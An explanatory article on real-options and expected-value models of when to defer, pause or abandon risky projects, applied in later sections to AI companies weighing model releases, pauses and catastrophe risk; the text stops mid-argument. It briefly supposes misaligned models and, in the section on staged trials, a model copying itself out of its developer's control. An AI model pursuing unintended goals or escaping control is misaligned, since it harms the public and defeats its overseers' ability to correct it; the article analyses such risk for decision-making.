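# When should a company abandon a risky project? Real-options and expected-value models, applied to AI companies

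## What does it mean to treat stopping a project as an option?

A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to take a business step such as investing, delaying, suspending or abandoning. The name comes from finance, where an option is a contract that lets its holder buy or sell an asset at a fixed price. In the 1970s economists began to apply the mathematics of these contracts to mines, factories and research programmes, because managers have a similar right to stop a project after seeing how it is going. Analysts use the method to estimate the value of that right and the best time to use it.

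### Expected value and net present value

All of these models rest on expected value, the sum of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Damodaran, who teaches finance at New York University, uses the example of a bet that pays 100 or loses 120 at even odds. Its expected value is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 120 = −10, so anyone who took the bet many times would lose about 10 per bet on average. Expected value is the usual starting point, but a company that can take a bet only once and could not survive losing 120 may reasonably want a stricter test.

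Most projects also spread their costs and receipts over years, and money due later is worth less than money in hand, which can earn a return in the meantime. At an interest rate of 10 percent, 110 due in a year is worth 100 today. Accountants call this conversion discounting. Net present value (NPV) is future receipts minus future costs, discounted to today:

NPV = −I + Σ E[Cₜ] / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here I is the outlay today, E[Cₜ] the expected net receipts in year t, and r the discount rate. Business schools teach managers to go ahead when the NPV is zero or more. The NPV excludes sunk costs, meaning money already spent that cannot be recovered.

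The rule is weak because it treats the plan as fixed. An analyst forecasts one stream of average receipts and discounts it as though the managers would carry on to the end whatever happened. Trigeorgis's primer *Real Options* proposes calculating a project's full value as its ordinary NPV plus the value of the managers' freedom to change course. The value of that freedom can be large enough to reverse the decision.

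### A project worth starting only because it can be stopped

Suppose a company can develop a product in two stages. The first costs 40 now. The second costs 100 and is due in a year, by which time the company will know whether the product has a market. The finished product will then be worth either 200 or 40, with equal probability. The discount rate is 10 percent.

If the company must finish whatever it starts, it gains 100 in the good case (200 − 100) and loses 60 in the bad one (40 − 100):

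NPV = −40 + (0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60) / 1.1 = −21.8

Now let it drop the project after the first stage. In the bad case it walks away and spends nothing more:

Value = −40 + (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0) / 1.1 = +5.5

The right to stop is worth the difference, 27.3, which is the avoided loss of 60 multiplied by its probability and discounted. The estimate of the product's prospects has not changed. Even when the plan works as intended, the company will spend 40 and get nothing back half the time.

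A wider spread of outcomes makes the right to stop more valuable. If the good case is worth 240 and the bad case nothing, the average is still 120, so the project's NPV is still −21.8 for a company that must finish it. For a company that can stop, the project is now worth 23.6, because the company gets the full increase in the good case and avoids the full decrease in the bad case by stopping.

This result holds only if the news arrives before the second payment and the managers act on it. If in practice they would finish anyway, the project is worth −21.8, even if the planning documents allow them to stop. The right to stop also does not make every project worth starting. Trigeorgis works through an oil investment that costs $104 million and is worth $100 million, an NPV of −4. Paying $44 million now and the balance in a year, with the right to withhold the balance, raises the value only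 to −1.33, so the company should still decline.

### The rights to defer, stage, suspend and abandon

The two basic financial options are a call, which is the right to buy an asset at a fixed price called the strike price, and a put, which is the right to sell at one. Damodaran points out in *The Promise and Peril of Real Options* that both are worth more when the asset's price swings more widely, because the holder doesn't have to exercise the option after a bad swing and can never lose more than they paid for it.

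Each of the main rights managers hold resembles one of these contracts. Each row of the table names one right and gives Trigeorgis's value for the oil investment when the company has only that right.

| Right | What the company may do | Financial likeness | Value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Invest now and carry on regardless | None | −4 |
| Defer | Hold the lease for a year and invest only if the oil price rises | Call | +25.07 |
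| Stage | Pay in instalments and stop before any of them | Call on the later stages | −1.33 |
| Suspend | Halt while revenue falls short of running costs, then restart | A call for each period of operation | Not calculated |
| Abandon | End the project and take what the assets are worth elsewhere | Put | +2.67 |

Deferral is the case that economists have studied most. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, imagines a factory that costs $800 and will make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal chances. At 10 percent interest, building now has an NPV of $300. The option to wait a year and build only if the price has risen is worth $386, so the company should wait. If the factory cost less than $642, the company should build immediately, because the year of lost sales would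 cost more than the information is worth.

A company that suspends a project halts the work but keeps the ability to restart it, and must pay to maintain idle equipment and staff. If it abandons the project, it ends the work permanently and recovers what it can. This saves the cost of maintenance but gives up the chance to profit if prospects improve.

How much a company can recover from an abandoned project depends on what it owns. *Real Options* (Li, James and colleagues, 2007), a review of research in business strategy, notes that assets specific to one firm or industry sell for little when the company exits, which makes the right to abandon less valuable. *Project Abandonment as a Put Option* (Kensinger, 1980) concludes that this right is worth most when a company puts ordinary, durable, widely used equipment to a novel and risky use, because the equipment keeps its resale value even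 if the new idea fails.

### How far the likeness to a put goes

Write V for the value of carrying on and A for what the company would recover by stopping. A company free to choose holds the larger of the two, and

max(V, A) = V + max(A − V, 0)

The last term is the payoff of a put with strike price A. *Valuing an Option to Abandon*, a teaching example from New York University, applies this to a hypothetical Disney investment in time-share property. The expected receipts are worth $254 million today, $4 million more than the outlay. Disney can sell its share back to the developer for $150 million at any time in the next five years. That right is a five-year put with a strike price of $150 million, and its value is added to the $4 million NPV.

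A put on a traded share can be priced precisely because a trader can reproduce its payoff in every case by combining the share with borrowing or lending at the riskless interest rate. The put must cost the same as this copy, or someone could make a riskless profit from the gap, so no one has to estimate the chance that the share will rise. The oil figures in the table rely on the same reasoning. Trigeorgis assumes an even chance that the oil price goes up, but values the project with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, which follow from the oil price and an 8 percent riskless rate.

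Most projects, such as a half-finished drug or an untested engine, have no such twin in the market, and Damodaran advises caution with option-pricing results in these cases. A project's value may also jump suddenly, while the standard Black-Scholes formula assumes smooth movement, and closing a plant takes longer than selling a share. The strike price, which here is the liquidation value, is uncertain too. Berger, Ofek and Swary (1995) let a firm's liquidation value vary, as the value of its business does. They still found that, after controlling for expected earnings, investors pay more for firms whose assets would fetch more in liquidation, so shareholders seem to price the right to quit.

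The reasoning still largely applies without a market price. For risks that no traded asset matches, Pindyck advises calculating the NPV of each strategy separately ("build now" and "wait and see" in the widget case) and choosing the highest. The two-stage example above used that method. But the company then has no outside check on its probabilities or its value for V, because both are its own estimates.

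A more fundamental objection, from Adner and Levinthal's *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004), is that managers influence the value of their project, whereas the holder of a share option cannot influence the share price. The managers' work also produces the evidence about the project's value. When a technology misses a target, they learn only that one approach failed within one budget and one period. No trial could show them that the technology cannot work. Projects also usually have no expiry date to force a decision, and the team running a project tends to see promise in it for longer than the executives who compare it with others. A company can protect its right to stop by fixing deadlines and criteria for failure in advance, but Adner and Levinthal warn that it will then drop some projects that had stumbled on something good.

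This is consistent with the method, in which the right to stop has value only if someone will use it. A company therefore cannot calculate that value with a formula and leave the arrangements for stopping until later.

### From abandonment value to a general theory

The idea of pricing the right to stop a project predates the mathematics of options. In *Abandonment Value and Capital Budgeting*, Robichek and Van Horne (1967) advised firms to abandon a project once its abandonment value exceeded the present value of its remaining expected cash flows. Edward Dyl and Hugh Long published a comment on the proposal two years later. Kensinger credits both pairs with bringing abandonment into cash-flow forecasts, but argues that they missed much of what makes the right valuable, such as the project's uncertainty and the flexibility of its assets.

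The tools for that came from decision theory and finance. In the 1960s decision theorists developed the decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events that an analyst solves by working back from the final outcomes to the present. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published their methods for pricing options on shares. *Valuing Oil Properties*, an article that compares the two approaches, dates the first applications of option pricing to real projects to Stewart Myers in 1977 and Stephen Ross in 1978.

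The classic case is a mine whose owner can close, reopen or abandon it as the price of the metal changes. It comes from Brennan and Schwartz's *Evaluating Natural Resource Investments* (1985). Castillo-Ramiré later valued a copper mine using the same numbers but a different method, and got very similar results, in *An application of natural resource evaluation using a simulation-dynamic programming approach*.

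*The Value of Waiting to Invest*, a 1982 working paper by McDonald and Siegel published in 1986, examines when to make an investment that can't be undone. Its opening example is a canal through the Everglades. The government can always build the canal later, but it can't restore the wetland, so it should wait until the benefits exceed the costs by a margin. Under ordinary assumptions, McDonald and Siegel found that the benefits should be twice the costs. They also noted that the same equations can be used to decide when to scrap a project that is already running, by swapping the roles of project value and scrap value. In 1994 Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought this research together in *Investment Under Uncertainty*, which later writers on real options cite as the standard treatment.

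### Hazard rates

In most of these models, the value of a project drifts up and down. McDonald and Siegel also considered a project whose value can drop to zero without warning, for example when a rival's invention makes a product worthless. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that such a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet.

Small hazards add up. With a hazard of 1 percent a month, the chance of getting through twelve months without a catastrophe is 0.99¹² = 0.886, so the chance of a catastrophe within the year is about 11.4 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because each month's risk applies only if the earlier months passed safely. Over five years at the same rate, the chance reaches 45 percent.

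McDonald and Siegel showed that a constant risk of a catastrophe that destroys the project affects the decision to invest in the same way as a higher interest rate. At 10 percent interest, a payment of 100 due in a year is worth 90.9 today. With a 1 percent monthly chance of losing it, it is worth 0.886 × 100 / 1.1 = 80.6, as though the interest rate were 24 percent. This shortcut is valid only if the catastrophe destroys nothing but the project. If it would also harm other people or the rest of the company, the analyst has to enter that harm as a separate loss.

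An AI company that trains a series of increasingly capable models pays for the project in stages. When tests or incidents suggest that a model is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend, the company can continue to the next stage, pause to learn more, or abandon that line of development and recover what it can. It has to choose before it knows whether the warning is correct, and continuing may itself be dangerous.

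## When should a company without rivals close a losing project?

The simplest case has one company with one project and no rivals. The project brings in revenue of x a year and costs a fixed c a year to run. Revenue follows a random walk in percentage terms, so a 10 percent fall is as likely when revenue is 50 as when it is 5. The company can close the project permanently at any time and sell what is left for a salvage value S. The exit threshold is the level of revenue at which closing becomes better than continuing.

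If a project has no salvage value, the obvious rule is to close it as soon as revenue drops below running costs. Robichek and Van Horne's rule gives the same answer when revenue has no trend, because today's revenue is then the best forecast for every later year. *Valuation of Exit Strategy under Decaying Abandonment Value* (Wang and Peng, 2015) quotes Dyl and Long's objection that it "may be more profitable to wait and abandon in the future".

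For example, suppose a project's revenue is 8 a year, its running costs are 10 and the interest rate is 8 percent. Next year revenue will move to either 14 or 2, with equal chances, and stay there. Expected revenue is still 8, so a company that had to run the project forever would expect to lose 2 a year. A company that can leave loses 2 by staying one more year. If revenue then falls, it closes the project. If revenue rises, it earns 4 a year from then on, which is worth 50 today. Staying is therefore worth 0.5 × 50 − 2 = 23, even though the project is losing money and expected revenue stays at 8.

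### Deriving the exit threshold

In the full model revenue moves continuously, with an average growth rate m (the drift) and a volatility σ, which is roughly the size of a typical percentage change over a year. The discount rate r must be higher than m. Write V(x) for the value of the running project to a company that will close it at the best moment. While the company keeps going, V must satisfy

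rV = (x − c) + m·x·V′ + ½σ²x²·V″

The left side is the return that owners require on an asset worth V. The right side is what they get: this year's profit, plus the change in value they expect from the trend in revenue, plus a term for volatility. V′ is the slope of the value curve and V″ its curvature. The curve bends upwards because closing limits the damage from bad news, so random movement adds to value on average. The solution is

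V(x) = x/(r − m) − c/r + A·xᵇ

The first two terms are the value of running the project forever. The last is the value of the right to close it. That right is worth almost nothing when revenue is very high, so b has to be negative. It is the negative root of the quadratic ½σ²b(b − 1) + mb − r = 0:

b = ½ − m/σ² − √[(½ − m/σ²)² + 2r/σ²]

Two unknowns remain, the constant A and the threshold x*, and two conditions determine them.

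Value matching requires the project to be worth exactly its salvage value at the moment of closing:

x*/(r − m) − c/r + A·x*ᵇ = S

Smooth pasting requires the value curve to meet the salvage value without a kink. S does not depend on revenue, so the slope at x* must be zero:

1/(r − m) + b·A·x*ᵇ⁻¹ = 0

If the curve instead sloped upwards where it met S, the company should have waited longer, because a small rise in revenue would bring a gain and after a small fall it could still collect S. If the curve sloped downwards, the project would be worth less than S just above the threshold, so the company should have closed it sooner.

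The second condition gives A·x*ᵇ = −x*/[b(r − m)]. Putting this into the first gives

x* = [b/(b − 1)] · (r − m) · (c/r + S)

This is the standard exit rule from Dixit and Pindyck's textbook. *On a Class of Optimal Stopping Problems with Applications to Real Option Theory* (Guerra, Nunes and Oliveira, 2018) extends the problem to profits that do not always rise with the market and to negative interest rates. Under the usual assumptions, its solution is the textbook rule.

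### How large a loss to tolerate

With a discount rate of 8 percent, no drift, running costs of 10 and no salvage value, (r − m)(c/r + S) equals 10. The threshold lies below 10, by an amount that depends only on volatility.

| Volatility | b | b/(b − 1) | Exit threshold | Yearly loss at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 percent | −1.56 | 0.61 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| 40 percent | −0.62 | 0.38 | 3.8 | 6.2 |

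At 20 percent volatility, a company whose revenue has fallen to 6.1 would lose 48.8 in present value if it ran the project forever. The right to close later is also worth 48.8, so the company is indifferent between closing now and continuing. If revenue is above 6.1, the right is worth more than the expected losses, and the company should continue.

Comparing closing rules directly gives the same answer. Suppose revenue is now 10, so that running the project forever would be worth zero. The project is worth 17.6 if the company plans to close it when revenue falls to 8, 22.5 if it plans to close at 6.1, 17.9 at 4, and only 8.1 at 2. Closing about two points too early or too late loses about a fifth of the value, so the rule is useful even with a rough estimate of volatility.

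The threshold also depends on the revenue trend. It rises from 6.1 to 7.7 if revenue tends to shrink by 5 percent a year, and falls to 5 if revenue tends to grow by 2 percent a year. A salvage value of 25 raises the threshold from 6.1 to 7.3, because the company gives up the interest on that money while it stays. Wang and Peng found effects in the same directions in a model with a limited number of exit dates. Higher volatility and faster growth lowered the threshold, while higher costs and a more valuable facility raised it. Each extra exit date added value, but less than the one before.

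Salvage values usually fall as equipment ages. Myers and Majd (1983), in *Calculating abandonment value using option pricing theory*, allowed for this by modeling the option to abandon a project as a put whose strike price, the salvage value, declines on a known schedule. They treated the project's receipts like dividends on a share.

Dixit's *Investment and Hysteresis* (1992) observes that firms often absorb operating losses for long periods. Rational waiting would explain this, but so would managers' emotional reluctance to quit.

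### Hysteresis

In the models so far, closing is free and permanent. Most companies have to pay to close, in severance or clean-up, and pay again to reopen. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, treated an active firm as having an option to close and an idle firm as having an option to open, each at a cost. The solution has a low threshold for closing and a high one for opening. Between them, an active firm stays open and an idle firm stays closed. Economists call this hysteresis, a term from physics for an effect that outlasts its cause.

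The band can be wide even when closing and reopening cost little. Suppose the company in the example pays 10, a year's running costs, to close and the same amount to reopen. Without uncertainty, it would count only the interest on each sum, 0.8 a year, so it would close when revenue fell to 9.2 and reopen when revenue rose to 10.8. With 20 percent volatility, the same equations give thresholds of about 6.6 and 15.5. The company therefore stays open if revenue falls from 16 to 12, but if it has already closed, it stays closed when revenue climbs back to 12, even though the forecasts are the same in both cases.

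An outsider therefore cannot conclude that a company is stubborn just because it keeps a losing project open, or timid just because it stays out of a profitable market. The project's history matters to the right decision because it affects the cost of switching now, not because of sunk costs.

### Suspension or abandonment

A company should close a losing project sooner if it can reopen it later. In the example, where closing costs 10, the revenue threshold for closing is 5.6 if the company can never return and 6.6 if it can return for another 10. If closing, reopening and standing idle all cost nothing, the company should close whenever revenue is below 10 and open whenever it is above 10, because it has no reason to tolerate a loss when it can return for free.

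Paused projects usually cost something to maintain. Suppose maintenance costs 1 a year and switching is free. The company should pause when revenue drops below 9, because running would then lose more than 1 a year, and restart when revenue rises back above 9. If revenue falls to about 4.5, the company should abandon the project, because a recovery is then too remote to justify the maintenance.

If maintaining an idle project costs 4 a year, the company should never pause it. Running the project loses less than keeping it idle until revenue falls to 6, and the company should already have closed it for good at 6.1. Whether a pause is worthwhile or just an expensive delay before closing depends on how much it costs to keep the staff, the equipment and the ability to restart.

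### When building reveals the cost

In the exit model, the company learns about market conditions whether or not it acts. Many unfinished projects are different, because nobody can find out how hard the work is without doing it. In *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, Pindyck (1992; final version 1993) separates this technical uncertainty from uncertainty about input costs, such as wages, materials and regulatory requirements, which change whether or not anyone is building.

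Two of Pindyck's examples show the opposite effects. In one, the first phase of a project costs $1 and has an even chance of finishing the job. Otherwise, a second phase costing $4 is necessary. The finished project is worth $2.80 and its expected cost is $3, so the ordinary NPV is negative. The company should still build the first phase, because it can't learn by waiting whether the second will be necessary, and it can quit if it is. The expected gain is −$1 + 0.5 × $2.80 = $0.40.

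In the other example, a project worth $3.20 costs $3 today, and next year it will cost either $2 or $4, with equal probability. The interest rate is zero. Building now earns $0.20. Waiting, and building only if the cost falls, earns 0.5 × (3.20 − 2) = $0.60 on average. The company learns next year's cost for free, so it should wait even though building now has a positive NPV.

In general, a company should continue a project while the expected cost of finishing it is below a critical level. Technical uncertainty raises that level. If the interest rate is zero and the standard deviation of the cost is half the expected cost, a company should start even when the expected cost is 20 percent above the project's value. Input-cost uncertainty lowers the critical level, usually by more than technical uncertainty raises it. In one of Pindyck's calculations, the critical cost for a project worth 10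 is 8.9 with no uncertainty and 4.9 when input costs fluctuate by 20 percent a year.

Pindyck applied the rule to American nuclear plants as of the end of 1982, when new safety regulations after the Three Mile Island accident were making costs hard to predict. A kilowatt of finished capacity was worth about $2,000 and cost $1,435 on average. The table gives the highest expected cost per kilowatt at which a utility should have gone ahead.

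| Technical uncertainty (standard deviation of cost) | Stable input costs | Fluctuating 7% a year | Fluctuating 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,550 | $1,251 | $867 |
| 17% | $1,609 | $1,260 | $871 |
| 46% | $1,881 | $1,293 | $887 |

The average plant passes the test only if input costs are stable. At the highest volatility, utilities should have stopped work even on plants that were 40 percent complete. Pindyck concluded that this seemed to justify some cancellations of the period, such as Marble Hill in Indiana, which was 35 percent built.

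At average costs, the model doesn't justify Cleveland Electric's decision to cancel its Zimmer plant when it was more than 90 percent complete. The last tenth would have cost about $144 per kilowatt, far below every figure in the table, so only much higher costs at that plant could justify the decision. Pindyck also assumed that a utility could stop for free and resume later, which makes stopping look better than it would if it were permanent. The range from 7 to 20 percent comes from six years of data and a judgement about how fast utilities expected costs to rise.

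### Research in stages

Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, had already studied projects where the benefit is uncertain and each stage of work reveals more about it. The company pays as it goes, receives nothing until the end, and can stop after any stage. Let C be the expected cost of the remaining work, μ the expected final benefit and σ now the standard deviation of that benefit. If σ shrinks in proportion to C as the work proceeds, the company should continue as long as

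C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

where Y is a normally distributed variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The right side is the average of Y over the cases in which it is at least μ.

Suppose finishing a project will cost 100. With no uncertainty, the company should continue only if the expected benefit is at least 100. This minimum falls to 79 with a standard deviation of 50, and to 30 with a standard deviation of 100. With a standard deviation of about 125, the company should continue even if it expects no benefit. It will probably never finish the project, but the next stages may show that the project is excellent, and the company can drop it if it is poor.

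Roberts and Weitzman advise starting with the stages that reveal the most per dollar, such as a seismic test before drilling for oil or wind-tunnel tests on a model aircraft. A company that follows this order should set a very low standard for continuing a project at the start and raise it as the cheap information runs out. Their formula assumes that beliefs change gradually, so it does not cover research in which a single result can settle whether the project is worth continuing.

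Weitzman, Newey and Rabin, in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, used the method to ask whether the US government should subsidise making liquid fuel from coal. In their main case, a $10 billion programme was worth continuing as long as the fuel was expected to cost at most $11 a barrel more than the price of oil.

In *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, Weeds (1999) modelled research in which both discoveries and the market are unpredictable, and found that a firm may do best to abandon research while it still expects a profit. Uncertainty favours continuing if only further work can resolve it, but favours waiting if it will resolve with time. Pindyck notes that if a separate study could resolve the uncertainty, the company can also pay for that study before deciding whether to build.

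### The limit on losses

All these results assume that a company can lose only the money it puts into a project. If it stays a year too long, it loses a year's running costs, and if it funds a hopeless stage of research, it loses the cost of that stage. Once it closes the project, it loses nothing more. More uncertainty is attractive because it adds to the possible gains while the losses remain capped. Even the nuclear calculation includes only the cost of building a plant and the value of its electricity, and leaves out the damage from an accident.

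## Does uncertainty favour waiting when continuing is the dangerous step?

Uncertainty favours the step that keeps both choices open. In the exit model, that step is continuing, because closing is permanent and a company that continues can still close next year. But if continuing could do irreparable harm, uncertainty favours pausing, because the company could not undo that harm but could still go ahead next year after a pause.

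### The irreversibility effect

A planner who expects to learn more should be slower to start a project that nobody can reverse, such as building on wild land. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did Claude Henry in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974). The result, which Henry called the irreversibility effect, holds even for a risk-neutral planner, who cares only about expected value. A planner who replaces the uncertain outcomes with their averages will take irreversible steps too often.

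Suppose a company can release a powerful model now or in a year. A safe model earns 20 in each of two years. The model has a 10 percent chance of being harmful, in which case the company loses 280 in the second year instead of earning 20, and withdrawing the model cannot prevent the loss. After one year the company will know which kind of model it has, whether or not it has released the model. The interest rate is zero.

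| Plan | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way back | 20 + 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 280 | 10 |
| Wait a year and release only if the model is safe | 0.9 × 20 | 18 |
| Release now, if withdrawal would prevent the harm | 20 + 0.9 × 20 | 38 |

Releasing now has a positive expected value, so it passes the ordinary NPV test. But waiting is better, because it gives up 20 in earnings to avoid an expected loss of 28. If the company could withdraw a harmful model in time, it should release at once.

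Waiting is worth 18 only because the company learns something. If it learned nothing, releasing in the second year would have an expected value of 18 − 28 = −10, so the company would never release the model and waiting would be worth nothing. Arrow and Fisher call this value of keeping the choice open quasi-option value. This value grows with uncertainty. If a safe model earned 30 in the second year and a harmful one lost 370, releasing now would still be worth 10, but waiting would be worth 27.

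### State hazard and step hazard

The example assumes that nothing bad can happen during the wait, but a paused AI company still has its existing models, which may also be dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates two sources of danger, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State hazard is the danger from the existence of a model with a given capability, and it builds up every month the model is in use. Step hazard is the danger from advancing to a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far the company advances, not how fast.

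A company that only slows down takes the same steps over more months, so its step hazard is unchanged and its state hazard increases. A full pause removes the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard continues unless the company also withdraws its current models.

Suppose the next step, building a stronger model, carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and the current model carries a 0.2 percent chance each month. A year's pause then carries a 2.4 percent chance of catastrophe. Counting only the risk until the stronger model exists, the pause improves the odds if it lowers the risk of the step below 7.8 percent. Safety research could achieve that, or the company could learn enough to avoid the step altogether. If the year produces neither safety improvements nor useful information, the pause only adds risk.

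*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) turns this comparison into a stopping rule for launching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most mental work. Under the rule, humanity should wait as long as the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a safe launch is greater than the yearly background risk of catastrophe. If another year of work would raise that chance from 90 to 91 percent, an improvement of 1.1 percent, waiting is worthwhile when the background risk is below 1.1 percent. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

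### Where the information comes from

Pindyck distinguishes uncertainty that only further work can resolve from uncertainty that resolves with time. The distinction matters even more here, because the work itself may cause the harm.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that time is enough. In their model, each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors already using the technology cannot switch back. The harm they suffer is proportional to the technology's power. A risk-neutral planner should switch a sector when

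this year's gain > μ × λ × η × (loss if the sector is stuck)

Here μ is the current estimated probability that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers μ, so more sectors should switch as time passes, usually slowly at first and then faster.

In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half the sectors using the technology would be stuck, and the harm would be one to five times a sector's output. μ then falls slowly, to 8.4 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3.3 percent after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 if it grows 1.8 points faster.

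Oddly, a better technology can take longer to spread. Under the formula, faster growth makes the first sectors switch sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but the most exposed sectors switch much later. Faster growth increases the harm from being stuck and puts more of the technology's value far in the future, where a few years' delay makes little difference. But when the harm is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption.

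These dates depend on the assumption that society learns about a disaster at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They note that society might learn from early use, which would justify experiments in a few sectors, but they leave that for later work. The model is less suited to human extinction than to economic harm because it subtracts damage from output one for one.

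Joshua Gans considers the opposite case in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025). If regulators learn about harms from real use, faster adoption generally lets them discover and respond to those harms sooner. The argument is stronger when they can reverse adoption.

The two-period example gives both results. Suppose the company learns nothing by waiting, but can learn whether the model is harmful by releasing it at one-tenth scale for the first year. If a harmful model does a tenth of the damage at that scale, the trial is worth 2 + 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 28 = 17.2, compared with 10 for a full release. If waiting a year would provide the same information, waiting is slightly better, at 18.

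The trial is only worth running if the harm it could cause is small too. That is plausible for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, since fewer users means fewer injuries. It is much less plausible for a model that might copy itself out of the company's control, because one copy could be enough to cause the full loss. If the small trial risks the full loss of 280, its value is 2 + 18 − 28 = −8. Tests in a sealed environment are meant to provide the information without that risk, and the case for pausing depends heavily on how well they work.

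A regulator who doesn't know which kind of learning applies could look for a rule that does tolerably well under all of them. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) studied this problem and, according to Gan's summary, found that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across the different ways of learning about a technology's dangers. Judging a rule by its worst case protects the regulator from relying on the wrong theory of learning, but it can mean moving more slowly than necessary if a better case turns out to be true.

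### The case that delay is costly

In the examples so far, a company that waits loses some earnings. Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that the real loss is in lives. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom compares launching one to risky surgery for a fatal disease.

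The first calculation takes an average remaining life of 40 years without superintelligence. If a successful launch gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. With a chance x that the launch kills everyone, an immediate launch increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

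That comparison is between launching now and never launching, so it gives no value to waiting. Bostrom's next model lets the risk fall as safety research continues. Let p be the risk of an immediate launch, r the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). The delay that maximises life expectancy is

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

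or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. The table gives some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
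| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits are best when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace, because a short wait is enough if research reduces the risk very quickly, and people die during the wait for almost no benefit if research barely reduces it.

These numbers are less reliable when safety research is slow, because the answer then depends on assumptions about the value of distant years. Bostrom first discounts future years at 3 percent, then makes life after the launch twice as good, and then adds diminishing returns to a longer life. With a 20 percent risk that halves every year, the best delay stays between 1.9 and 2.6 years through all three changes. With a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, the changes move the answer from launching now to waiting 29 years, back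 to launching now, and then to waiting 4.4 years.

All of these delays are fixed in advance, so the model leaves out option value. Bostrom adds it in a later version, where the risk is unknown and the developer runs a new test each time research has cut the risk by another 20 percent. A system with a 30 percent chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 30 percent of the time. The best plan is then to launch soon if the tests go well and hold back if they don't, instead of setting a date in advance. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but can rarely distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

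Bostrom expects research to be most productive just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. For many of the settings, the best course is therefore to develop AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

### What the critics dispute

Critics have mostly accepted the arithmetic and objected to what Bostrom counts. Bostrom acknowledges that the model covers only people alive today, and he leaves future generations for separate work. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that researchers are responsible for which half of the problem they choose to publish first. He also argues that most people would reject the gamble even for themselves, and that nobody should take it without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

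The best delay can differ by decades depending on whether we count the lives of people now alive or the survival of humanity. Suppose the launch risk is 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. Bostrom's formula gives a delay of 8.1 months, because people now alive die at a rate of 2.5 percent a year. If what matters is humanity's survival, the relevant background risk is instead the chance of extinction from other causes. If that chance is 0.1 percent a year, Binder's rule gives a delay of about 29 years.

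Commenters in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* pointed out other omissions. Some said that a failed launch could be worse than death, for example by leading to permanent servitude, which would lower the acceptable risk. Others asked why the main models give so little weight to medical research as another way to extend lives. Bostrom largely agrees about medical research. He says that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, because most people alive now could expect to survive the wait.

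Bostrom also defends the narrow view as one part of a larger moral position and says the models don't support any policy by themselves. That is a reasonable defence, but it means that nobody should treat 97 percent, the point at which one group's average lifespan stops increasing, as an acceptable risk.

### Can a company undo a pause?

The case for waiting depends on the company being able to go ahead later. If a pause might become permanent, both choices are irreversible, and the company has to compare what it could lose from each.

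Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of an extremely long pause in AI development is low, because people will not forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. Grace compares the worry to that of a person on fire who refuses help in case they can never get warm again.

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), by the pseudonymous wolajacy, argues that rapid progress depends on growing investment, which depends on momentum, debt prices and market sentiment. It says a pause would probably break the momentum and start an "AI winter", a long period of little funding when only gradual improvements in computer chips would drive progress.

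In the two-period example, let q be the chance that the company can restart after its year of waiting. Waiting is then worth 18q. It beats an immediate release if

expected harm avoided > earnings lost during the pause + (1 − q) × expected later earnings

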